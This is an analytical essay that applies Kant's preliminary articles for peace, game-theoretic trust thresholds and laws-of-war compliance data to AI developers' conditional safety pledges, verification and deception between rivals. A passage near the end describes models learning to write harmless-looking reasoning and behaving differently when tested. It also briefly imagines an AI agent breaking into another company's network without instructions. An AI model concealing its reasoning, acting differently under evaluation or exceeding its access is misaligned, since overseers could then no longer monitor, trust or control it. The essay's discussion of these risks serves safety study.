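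| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close race in which at least one competitor is careless | No specific commitment |

People who worry about a race fear the open case most. In April Anthropic added a sentence about situations outside the list, and it remains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version in force at the start of December. In such situations, the company writes, "we would strongly consider pausing". This requires the company to consider a pause but lets it decide against one.

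The first commitment also sets a higher bar for starting the duty to delay than for ending it. The duty begins only when there is "clear evidence" that Anthropic has a lead, but it ends as soon as Anthropic no longer believes it has one. A company under commercial pressure will find it easier to stop believing it is ahead than to prove that it is.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs which safeguards its most dangerous models need. In the announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" (quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). It attached four conditions: it would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed", publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess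 that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contained a looser clause, under which the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

The two more detailed clauses differ most when nobody knows what the competitors are doing, which is most of the time. OpenAI's requirements apply by default, and a rival's carelessness may loosen them. Anthropic's duty to delay does not apply by default, and a rival's carefulness, or its absence from the frontier, brings it into force. So in the dark, OpenAI's safeguards stay up and Anthropic's delay never starts. (The comparison isn't quite even, because OpenAI's clause concerns safeguards on a model while Anthropic's list also concerns whether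 to build one. Anthropic also keeps a set of protections that it promises to maintain whatever others do.)

Both companies pass the question about ends, since each still says publicly that the risks need containing. Both justify the delay by claiming that acting alone would be useless or worse. Anthropic does somewhat better on when the delay ends, because it names a condition, which is strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make the case for their own safety. But because the condition covers all of them, one reckless laboratory could postpone the duty indefinitely. OpenAI's four conditions cover how it may lower its requirements but not when it would raise them again.

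OpenAI's clause may not last. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had begun to rewrite the framework by August. However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the framework to a new model in September.

Critics doubt that these policies restrain anyone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, argues that the companies spent years stalling regulation that would have bound them all. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said.

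If Tegmark is right, the companies fail Kant's test, though the wording of their policies can't show it. A party that excuses its delay by citing the lack of common rules, while working to prevent them, has lost sight of the purpose. The charge doesn't fit every company equally well, and it is hard to say how the race would have gone if such laws had passed. But it does give a usable standard, which is that a developer that says it can't act alone should be visibly helping to create conditions in which it wouldn't have to.

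### Open conditions and hidden reservations

The first article allows no such delay. Kant's example is two states that sign a peace because both are too exhausted to fight. One of them keeps quiet about an old claim it means to revive at the first good opportunity. Kant says such a treaty is only a ceasefire and the trick is beneath a ruler's dignity. A true peace cancels every existing cause of war, including those that neither side knows about yet but somebody might later find in the archives.

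An openly conditional pledge is a public promise of restraint that states in advance which conduct by rivals would release the promiser. Such a pledge is only a ceasefire, but Kant's first article allows ceasefires as long as they aren't presented as peace, and here the condition is public. A competitor who reads OpenAI's clause knows that its own carelessness might lead OpenAI to lower its safeguards, and can plan accordingly.

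Kant's footnote on permissive laws bears on how specific the condition must be. In it, he complains about legislators who announce a prohibition and then add exceptions as cases arise. He wanted the conditions written into the law itself, and he regretted that people had so quickly given up on a prize question from Count von Windischgrätz, who had asked how to draft contracts that nobody could dispute. A pledge that met the count's standard would specify the rival's act, the evidence for it and the permitted response. A clause that lets a company revise its policy whenever it likes specifies none of these, so although the clause is public, rivals can learn almost nothing from it about what the company will do.

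Anthropic's old promise fell between an open condition and a hidden reservation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the February revision, Karnofsky (2026), who works at the company, writes that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy, and that its text had specifically warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. But he grants that it had "been easy to get the impression" that the company was binding itself irrevocably.

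The reservation was in print, so it wasn't hidden. Still, a company has some duty to correct the public if it knows people have taken its promise for something firmer and it gains trust and recruits from their mistake. Kant's remark about archives also suggests that a claim buried in a document doesn't become fair just because somebody could have found it.

Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others pressed on, "has not yet arisen". The timing of the change can be read charitably, since the company announced it beforehand instead of breaking its word under pressure, or suspiciously, since the company dropped its promise to pause before the promise had ever required a pause. Neither reading shows that Anthropic meant from the start to drop the promise, as a hidden reservation would require.

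Intentions leave traces, though, and some kinds of evidence are better than others at telling an open condition from a cover story:

- **Dated texts.** If the condition was in print before anyone invoked it, the company can't have invented it afterwards. Anthropic publishes its old versions with a log of changes, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives safety goals that it has completed or altered.
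- **Published reasons for each release.** OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment. Under Version 3.0, if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that others already impose, it must describe how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. Where that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.
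- **Internal plans.** Preparing to resume proves nothing by itself, since an honest company would also get ready in case its rivals defected. What matters is whether the date for resuming depends on them. A fixed date that takes no account of what they do would be close to proof of a hidden reservation.
- **Lobbying.** What a company asks legislators for in private shows whether it wants the common rules whose absence it regrets in public.

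Only insiders can see a company's internal plans, and the outside assessors that companies now admit may not be looking for those plans. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a programme, announced in November 2026, that covers the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. An assessor could confirm that every safeguard works without learning what the managers plan to do.

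In October the press obtained a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates were furious because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The bill would have required the government to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic promised to revise it. Six weeks later Amodei was arguing in public that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed. The change may reflect bad drafting, a real change of mind or the backlash. It doesn't prove bad faith, but outsiders would have known less about what Anthropic wanted without the leak.

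### The calls for shared restraint

During 2026 the companies and their employees, who had been explaining why they couldn't stop alone, began asking for ways to coordinate a stop. In June, The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that frontier developers should set up a coordinated and verifiable way to slow down or pause, to be used if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. By then Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its own software. Soon afterwards Amodei said that countries and laboratories would all have to agree to a pause, according to 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*.

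Sceptics thought the proposal insincere, unworkable or both. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that it came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was no chance of a slowdown and that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk endorsed the idea three months later, but endorsing a slower pace is easy, and Giansiracusa's prediction was about actually slowing down.

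*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July, is the call that best fits Kant's test. It asks for the tools to slow down together, which are the condition for ending the delay, and doesn't ask any company to stop. The usual objection that China or a competitor would carry on doesn't apply, because nobody loses a lead by building the tools. The letter's weakness is that a government can study such tools for years, and companies could meanwhile cite the studies as a reason to keep going.

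Amodei's essay of September 2026 turned the call into a plan, which immediately raised the question of who should be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He objects to letting the industry police itself, even if Amodei's worry is sincere. Kant's account of the state of nature supports him, since each company would be judging its own case when it decided whether its rivals had done enough.

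The second essay, in November, partly meets this objection by proposing laws instead of promises. Amodei wants legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. He also wants it to pace the frontier in general and set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of this programme but rejects the strategy behind it. Anthropic hopes to lead a "race to the top", in which its good practices shame competitors into copying them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that to lead, the company also has to race toward superintelligence, and so draws the others into both races. Kant makes the same complaint about standing armies, and good safety practices don't answer it unless they spread faster than the race speeds up.

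Amodei also announced that, whatever others do, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. The law he proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The gap shows fairly exactly how much restraint Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone. This approach is consistent with Kant's rules for delay, because the company states the full duty, performs part of it now and says what would bring in the rest. But if Congress never passes the law, the 14-day wait will be the only one.

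Amodei makes one promise in the essay that doesn't depend on what rivals do. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't say what evidence would change the company's mind, and he also insists that authoritarian states must not get there first, which would be a strong motive not to change it. Rivals and the public therefore can't tell when Anthropic would stop. They may learn more soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap sets a date for a policy framework on the pace of development. If that framework specifies what others must do and how anyone would check it, outsiders will know what would end Anthropic's delay.

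## What later agreements need and which acts rule them out

A developer that holds back relies on its estimate of what its rivals will do. Kant thought some trust had to survive a war for the two sides to make peace, but he didn't say how much. A simple model shows what the amount depends on.

Suppose two rival developers must each choose between racing and restraint, such as not starting a larger training run. Neither knows what the other will choose. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other's follow the same pattern.

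| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint then yields 4p on average, and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ p + 2, which means p must be at least 2/3. This minimum probability is the trust threshold. If each developer thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to hold back, both will race, although both would prefer that neither did.

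Verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, can lower the threshold. A developer that detects a rival's secret training run in its first weeks can resume its own before it falls far behind, so it loses less by restraining alone. Suppose this raises the payoff of restraining alone from 0 to 1. Restraint then yields 3p + 1, and the threshold falls to 1/2. The two developers who were 60 per cent confident can now both hold back, even though their confidence in each other hasn't changed.

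### What a breach does to trust

Now suppose a developer is 80 per cent confident that its rival is trustworthy and would restrain itself under an agreement, rather than an opportunist that would race. The rival then commits an act of treachery, such as proposing a joint halt and training straight through it. Suppose the probability of such an act is 0.1 for a trustworthy company, perhaps because of one bad manager, and 0.6 for an opportunist. Out of 100 such rivals, 8 of the 80 trustworthy ones and 12 of the 20 opportunists would commit it. Only 8 of the 20 offenders are trustworthy, so the developer's trust falls to 0.4. That is below both thresholds, and verification of the kind just described would no longer be enough.

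An ordinary hostile act, such as cutting prices to take a rival's customers, reduces trust much less. If a trustworthy company would do it with probability 0.5 and an opportunist with probability 0.6, trust falls only to about 0.77. The price cut may well cost the victim more money than the false offer, but it is weak evidence about whether the company that made it would keep an agreement, because honest companies cut prices too.

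Acts of ordinary hostility can still add up. If they are independent, four reduce trust to just below 2/3, and about ten do as much damage as one act of treachery.

With the same numbers, a developer that passes up a chance to commit the treacherous act also raises its rival's trust from 0.8 to 0.9. If honest developers answer treachery with treachery half the time, holding back raises trust only to 0.83. A developer that retaliates in kind therefore makes it harder for every honest company, including itself, to show that it would keep its word.

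Trust is easier to recover in the model than in Kant's account. To bring trust back from 0.4 to 2/3, the offender must do something that a trustworthy company is three times as likely to do as an opportunist, such as opening its data centres to inspectors. With verification in place, trust has to recover only to 1/2, so an act that a trustworthy company is one and a half times as likely to do is enough.

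This analysis puts Kant's thought into terms he never used, and it captures only the trust reading of the sixth article, since on the principle reading treachery is wrong whatever the value of p. It also depends on the assumed payoffs. If the payoff for racing against a restrained rival were 5 instead of 3, restraint would require 4p to be at least 3p + 2, which no probability can satisfy. Whenever that payoff is above 4, even a developer that is certain of its rival's restraint will race, so trust alone is not enough and an agreement needs penalties or some other change in the incentives.

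### Which game the developers are playing

Researchers who have modelled the AI race, mostly as a contest between two countries, disagree about whether trust would be enough. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it would. They start from the belief among advocates of racing that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it is finished. Losing control of the system would be a catastrophe for the country that built it, and the few people who did control it could overthrow their own government. Each country should therefore prefer that nobody builds it, and race only if it expects the other to. They call this a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure as the first table.

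Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing against restraint, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. Their printed table fits their argument only if each cell lists the column player's payoff first. With these payoffs, the trust threshold is just 1/9, which fits their claim that verification could be "far from perfect" and still make cooperation possible.

But in another example from the same paper, the United States goes ahead with building superintelligence despite a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. If it held back, there would be a 20 per cent chance of China building one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. On those figures, it would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would too. This threshold is much higher than the payoff table's 1/9, largely because the payoffs for a world without superintelligence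 differ. Such a world is five times as good as one where one's own side controls superintelligence in the payoff table, but no better in the American example.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the race is a matter of trust and when it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all important tasks. Let A be its value to the country that develops it first, B its value to the other country, and c the damage that both suffer if either one accelerates. Let x, which is less than one half, be the chance that a cautious country develops AGI first when the other accelerates.

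If both countries are cautious, each has an even chance of arriving first. A country that accelerates against a cautious rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and suffers damage c. When the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other. The trust threshold is then (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2. The threshold is 2/3 if the damage is 3, and 1/4 if the damage is 8. If the damage is 1, accelerating is the better choice however much the countries trust each other.

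They also study a version with many rounds, in which the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until somebody reaches AGI. Caution can then last even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that it pays better in the meantime and AGI probably won't arrive soon. This suggests that agreements become harder to sustain as the finish gets closer. In one variant, each country deters the other by threatening to accelerate for good if it cheats. That threat requires no deceit, but it works only if a country can find out that the other has cheated. (Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate during the race, which could also create conditions for cooperation.)

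Rivals are rarely equal, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) account for the gap between them in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They assign racing a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and ask how bad losing control must be, compared with how good it is to win safely, before a country prefers to pause. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, the answer depends on how much a country trusts its rival to pause when losing control is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. If losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, a country needs to be about 79 per cent sure that its rival will pause. If it is four times as bad, the country needs to be only 31 per cent sure.

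The result changes when one country is well ahead. If the leader would win nine times out of ten when both follow the same policy, the laggard prefers to race unless losing control is more than about 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. This holds even if the laggard is certain that the leader will pause. The leader's honesty doesn't help, because the laggard is acting out of self-interest rather than suspicion.

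An agreement to pause can be feasible in theory and still need more trust than any two rivals have. A LessWrong post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, offers the rule of thumb that if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, such an agreement becomes feasible once the probability of catastrophe reaches 10 per cent. At exactly 10 per cent, though, each side would have to be certain that the other would pause. If losing is as bad as winning is good, as the post assumes, the probability has to rise to 20 per cent before the confidence each side needs falls to 44 per cent.

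These models can't show which game real developers are playing, because that depends on how leaders rate the danger. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of Roussel and colleagues' four-world model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, acknowledges that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the risk. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding players would leave less room for a pause, which matters when half a dozen companies are competing.

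The estimate of p may be wrong too. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and suspect that American companies with a stake in the matter have exaggerated the threat. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the exaggeration is widely believed. If an American government wrongly put p at 0.3 and raced, China would see this and race too, which would soon make the estimate correct.

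### Whether limits survive breaches in war

Wars are better evidence than models of what happens to a limit after one side breaks it. In 1863 Abraham Lincoln issued the Lieber Code, rules for the Union armies drafted by the jurist Francis Lieber. Its article 16 comes close to Kant's sixth preliminary article. It permits deception but not perfidy, and excludes from military necessity "any act of hostility which makes the return to peace unnecessarily difficult".

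Lieber's "unnecessarily difficult" is a weaker claim than Kant's "impossible", but it is easier to evade because a general can nearly always argue that an act was necessary. Lieber also let armies retaliate, but only to protect themselves against further outrages and never for mere revenge. He warned that unjust retaliation would lead both sides step by step toward savagery.

The political scientist James Morrow tested how well states comply with such rules in practice. According to New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*, his data cover all wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion in 1899 to the Gulf War in 1991. He split each war into pairs of opposing states and scored each side's conduct on nine issues, such as the treatment of prisoners. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, a draft of his later book, rates compliance as full, high, low or none.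 He then estimated how closely each side's conduct followed the enemy's, correcting for the influence each has on the other.

Morrow found that states mostly answer violations with violations. Where both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, an enemy's move from full compliance to none lowered a state's own compliance by roughly one level, for example from high to low. These responses were 28 to 162 per cent stronger than where only one side or neither had ratified. Morrow says this is not tit for tat, however. The responses seldom matched the original violation, and a typical limit weakened after a breach but did not disappear.

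One-sided restraint was rare. Morrow looked for cases in which one side followed the rules fully or almost fully while the other frequently committed major violations. In most of them, the better-behaved side had little ability to retaliate. It chose not to retaliate in only seven cases, all concerning the enemy's wounded. This is discouraging for anyone who expects AI developers to keep limits that their rivals ignore. It suggests that few will follow a norm backed only by conscience, though it doesn't refute Kant, whose claim was about what states must do.

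The results for particular issues are more encouraging. Armistices and ceasefires, the issue closest to Kant's concern with broken surrenders, have the second-best record of the eight that Morrow ranks, behind chemical and biological weapons. Treatment of civilians has the worst. Morrow explains the ranking by who is able to break each rule. Soldiers can't use gas unless their commanders supply it, and breaking a ceasefire is usually up to local commanders, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian. When individuals can easily break a rule, the enemy can't tell a stray crime from a policy, and retaliation escalates.

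A false offer to halt training would resemble a broken ceasefire, because only a company's leaders could make one. A rival that uncovered it would have little doubt about their intent. But an employee who copies a file, or an AI agent that breaks into another company's network without instructions, is more like the stray soldier. Developers therefore need a quick and believable way to tell each other that an incident was an accident.

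Written commitments were also associated with better compliance. On issues where individuals have little scope for violations, both sides complied fully in 59 of 104 cases (57 per cent) when both had ratified the treaty, and in 44 of 119 (37 per cent) when neither had. This may be partly because states that intend to comply are more willing to sign. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) found that ratification by a democracy signals an intention to comply, but that ratification made no difference to how other states behaved on their own. Morrow's book, *Order within Anarchy*, adds that violations tend to come early in a war. If the same holds for agreements between developers, inspectors should be in place before an agreement takes effect.

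In the Kupreškić judgment of January 2000, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled on six Bosnian Croats accused over an attack on the village of Ahmići that killed more than a hundred Muslims. The defence pointed to crimes by the other side, but the judges replied that most of the law protecting people in war imposes absolute obligations that don't depend on reciprocity, because it exists to benefit human beings, not states. They compared this development to Kant's categorical imperative, his principle that a duty binds us whatever others do.

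The judges' reasoning is strongest for third parties. The villagers of Ahmići had broken no rule, so crimes by soldiers on their side couldn't cancel their protection. Likewise, a developer can't justify exposing the public to a dangerous model by pointing out that a competitor did so first. The reasoning offers less support for protecting a rival that has itself cheated, because that rival isn't an innocent bystander. The ban on deceiving such a rival has to rest on Kant's arguments or on the public's interest in agreements that hold.

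Reciprocity also remains part of the law. In his doctoral dissertation, Bryan Peeler identifies many places in the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols where it is still expected, and examines how the United States used such provisions concerning prisoners in Vietnam and in the War on Terror. Morrow's data end nine years before the Kupreškić judgment, so they can't show whether states have since come to behave as the judges said they must.

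### Closing off an agreement without deceit

Treachery damages the trust that an agreement needs. An agreement also needs something left to control and a way to check on it, and a developer can damage either without lying to anyone.

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is the clearest case of an act that rules out a later agreement. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, copy it and train away its safeguards. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, no later agreement can get them back. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work, before anyone has decided to use it. Such a switch could stop the next training run, but it would be hard to use on copies already running on private machines around the world.

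There is a serious case for openness. Outside researchers can examine an open model without asking its maker's permission, small companies and poorer countries can build on it, and no single firm or government controls who may use it. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. Openness may also make restraint easier. Roussel and colleagues find that a mutual pause is more easily stable when the winner's advantage is smaller, and a leader that shares its model gives up some of its advantage. But sharing a model also equips new competitors, and Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder when there are more of them.

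How far an open release rules out later agreements depends on how the model compares with what is already public. Releasing a model no more capable than last year's open models rules out almost none, but releasing the most dangerous model in the world rules out many. Barnett and Scher expect the open release of highly capable models to help malicious users build weapons. Releasing too early is also harder to correct than waiting too long, because a developer can't take back a published model. But waiting keeps the model from everyone who would have used it, so this is a reason for caution with frontier models, not for a general ban on open release.

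Hiding computing capacity directly undermines verification. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres, which Katzke and Futerman think states could easily observe with satellites and other national means. They would add whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described how such controls might work. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were training, the developer would keep records showing how the run produced those weights, and inspectors would check that the records matched the snapshots. Inspectors would also have to track the supply of chips, since a developer with a secret stock could train models without inspection.

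In the first model, a hidden data centre cancels the benefit of verification, so the level of trust needed for an agreement rises from 1/2 back to 2/3. Two rivals who trust each other at 0.6 can then no longer make an agreement, even though neither has lied.

Hiding a data centre looks more like camouflage than like a false surrender. A developer may also have good reasons for secrecy, since rivals and criminals want to steal its models. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten the inspected state's security. Katzke and Futerman believe that a superintelligence project would avoid this problem because it would be separate from civilian AI. That seems optimistic while the same data centres serve customers and train new models.

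The sensible distinction is between hiding what happens inside a facility and hiding that the facility exists. The United States and the Soviet Union drew a similar line in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors, and not to deliberately conceal things in ways that impeded verification. Both kept many military secrets but gave up those that would have made the treaty impossible to check. This kind of checking may not always work for AI. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and then counting data centres would prove little.

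Developers can also make the models themselves impossible to read. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators study it for signs of deception or dangerous plans. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who included researchers from several rival laboratories, warned that this opportunity was fragile. Some kinds of training could teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless, and new designs could let it reason without words. Evaluators have few good substitutes because, as Rendall and colleagues note, frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently when they do.

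An agreement limiting models' abilities or inclinations would require somebody to establish what those are in a given model. A company that trains away the evidence makes such an agreement much harder to check, possibly for its own staff as well as for its rivals. This will often be unintended, because a model's reasoning can become unreadable as a side effect of making the model faster or more capable. Training away the evidence is more reversible than releasing weights, because the company can train its next model differently.

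These acts are treachery only if the developer has promised not to do them, so Kant's strict ban doesn't otherwise cover them. His rules for delay do cover them, because a developer that says it is waiting for verification loses sight of that goal if it hides its chips or makes its models unreadable.

### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026 and did not write down some of what they reportedly agreed. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint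 guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This is the most specific commitment, but it appeared in no written statement released after the talks, as Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) points out.

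An oral understanding like this does little to raise either side's estimate of p. If a Chinese or American weapon selected a target without human supervision, each government could describe the promise differently, and neither could point to a text. Morrow argues that states need clear lines that both sides publicly accept to tell a deliberate violation from an accident. "Always under human control" is too vague for that, since it could mean that a person approves every strike or only that a person switched the system on.

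The incident channel may be more useful than the guardrails. It lets each government explain an accident before the other mistakes it for policy, and restraint in war has most often broken down over that mistake. But Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries whose interests favour cooperation still need ways to verify each other's commitments. A telephone line can't verify anything, because a government that has trained a model in secret can use the line to deny it.

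## Deception about capabilities, plans and safety

A government that has trained a model in secret can refuse to answer questions about it, which deceives nobody. It can also disguise the project so that foreign analysts mistake it for something else, or deny having trained the model. Companies have the same options. A company can keep quiet about its next model or use a ruse, such as giving the project a dull code name and letting competitors think the team works on search. It can also make a false statement where others have to rely on its word, as in a safety report or in talks on a joint limit. Such a statement damages the trust that an agreement needs far more than silence or a code name does.

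### The legal line between ruse and perfidy

The modern law of war draws a similar line in article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading enemies to believe that the law of war protects them, or obliges them to spare someone, with the intent to betray that belief. Its examples are a false surrender or flag of truce, pretended wounds, pretended civilian status, and misuse of the emblems of the United Nations or a neutral state. The article permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.

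A general may therefore broadcast a false invasion date but not a false offer of truce, because the enemy is entitled to rely on the offer. This holds even if the false date leads to more deaths.

No treaty specifies which of each other's statements AI developers may rely on, so the line between acceptable deception and betrayal has to depend on a statement's purpose. A rival has no right to know a launch date, and a developer hasn't betrayed a rival that guesses the date wrongly from a code name. But a developer does betray a rival if it misdescribes its own models to get the rival to hold back, because the rival lowers its guard in reliance on that description, like soldiers who walk out to accept a surrender.

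In section 57 of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant goes further than the treaty by banning the spreading of false reports, but he doesn't explain why a planted rumour would destroy more trust than a decoy. One likely reason is that a decoy fools only the enemy who is looking for it, while a rumour travels through newspapers and neutral countries and deceives everyone it reaches. This makes Kant's rule better for AI developers. If a company leaks a false story about a breakthrough to unsettle a competitor, investors, legislators and safety researchers will read it too.

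### Korsgaard on lying to a liar

In a 1797 essay, Kant notoriously says that a householder may not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, argues that Kant's own principles give two different answers to this case.

Under the first principle, the Formula of Universal Law, people may act only on maxims that they could will everyone to follow. Korsgaard takes this to mean that a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone did it. A false promise to repay a loan fails because no lender would believe such promises if everyone short of money made them. Most lies fail for the same reason. But a murderer who asks questions at the door has usually hidden his intentions and assumes the householder doesn't know them. Even if everyone always lied to murderers, this one would still believe the lie, because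 he thinks the householder takes him for an ordinary caller.

The lie survives Kant's publicity test in the same way. The householder could announce in advance that he lies to murderers, and the lie would still work on a murderer who thought the householder didn't know he was one. Korsgaard concludes that a deceiver puts himself in a "morally unprotected position", though she admits that the maxim evades the test more than it passes it.

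The second principle, the Formula of Humanity, forbids treating anyone merely as a means. Korsgaard's test is whether the other person could possibly agree to the way one is acting, not whether she would mind. Suppose a friend asks you for a loan and falsely promises to repay it. If you know the promise is false and hand over the money anyway, you are giving a gift, not accepting a false promise. A lie works only on someone who doesn't know it is a lie, so nobody can agree to one, not even the murderer. By this principle every lie is wrong, because the liar uses another person's reason as a tool.

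Korsgaard reconciles the two answers using the political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between the principles of a fully just society and the principles for dealing with injustice and bad conditions. She treats the Formula of Humanity as an ideal to live up to in ordinary life. When doing so would make someone a tool of evil, the ideal becomes a goal to work towards, and it still helps in choosing the least bad option. The Formula of Universal Law is a minimum standard that holds even in the worst circumstances. Kantians therefore need special principles for dealing with evil, and Korsgaard finds a model for them in Kant's laws of war. Under those laws, a state may defend itself, but the distant goal of peace governs how it fights.

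The permission to lie to a deceiver is narrow. It comes from his method rather than his aims, so nobody may lie to people just because their purposes seem bad. Korsgaard imagines a philanthropist who poses as a pollster to find deserving people to give money to. Someone who sees through the pose could lie to qualify for the money. Korsgaard can't show that this lie is forbidden, but she sees no good reason to tell it and thinks it best to tell the man that you know what he is doing. She also assumes that the conversation takes place outside any institution and that nobody has sworn to tell the truth. In the lectures she quotes, Kant describes a lie as a weapon of defence for someone who can't save himself by staying silent.

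### Whether a developer may lie to a rival that lies

This argument applies to very little of what a developer would want to do in response to a rival's lie. The householder's lie blocks the murderer's deception by denying him the answer he came for. If a rival has inflated its safety results, a developer doesn't block that deception by inflating its own results in return.

A competitor's employee who poses as a customer to draw out technical details is more like the murderer. Even then, the developer can usually decline to answer. The householder's refusal would give the victim away, because people normally answer a question like the murderer's. But a company that never comments on unreleased models reveals nothing by refusing, so it can protect itself by silence and doesn't meet Kant's condition for a permissible lie.

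The developer also has more to lose than the householder from announcing its policy. Korsgaard concedes in a note that a householder who says he lies to murderers stops being a reliable source of information, and that a murderer who feels suspected will look elsewhere, which suits the householder. A developer negotiating a joint limit needs its rivals to ask it questions and believe the answers. Announcing that it lies to liars would defeat this, as would announcing that it makes false offers to cheats. The developer's lie therefore fails the publicity test that the householder's lie evades.

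The murderer is also the only person who hears the householder's lie. But when a frontier developer describes its models, governments use the description to decide what to regulate, evaluators use it to decide what to test, and the public uses it to judge them both. None of them has deceived the developer, so Korsgaard's argument gives no permission to lie to them. The developer might try to confine the lie to a private call with the rival, but the rival may well repeat it to its own government. The developer would also have to keep the lie out of every later document that a regulator might compare with it.

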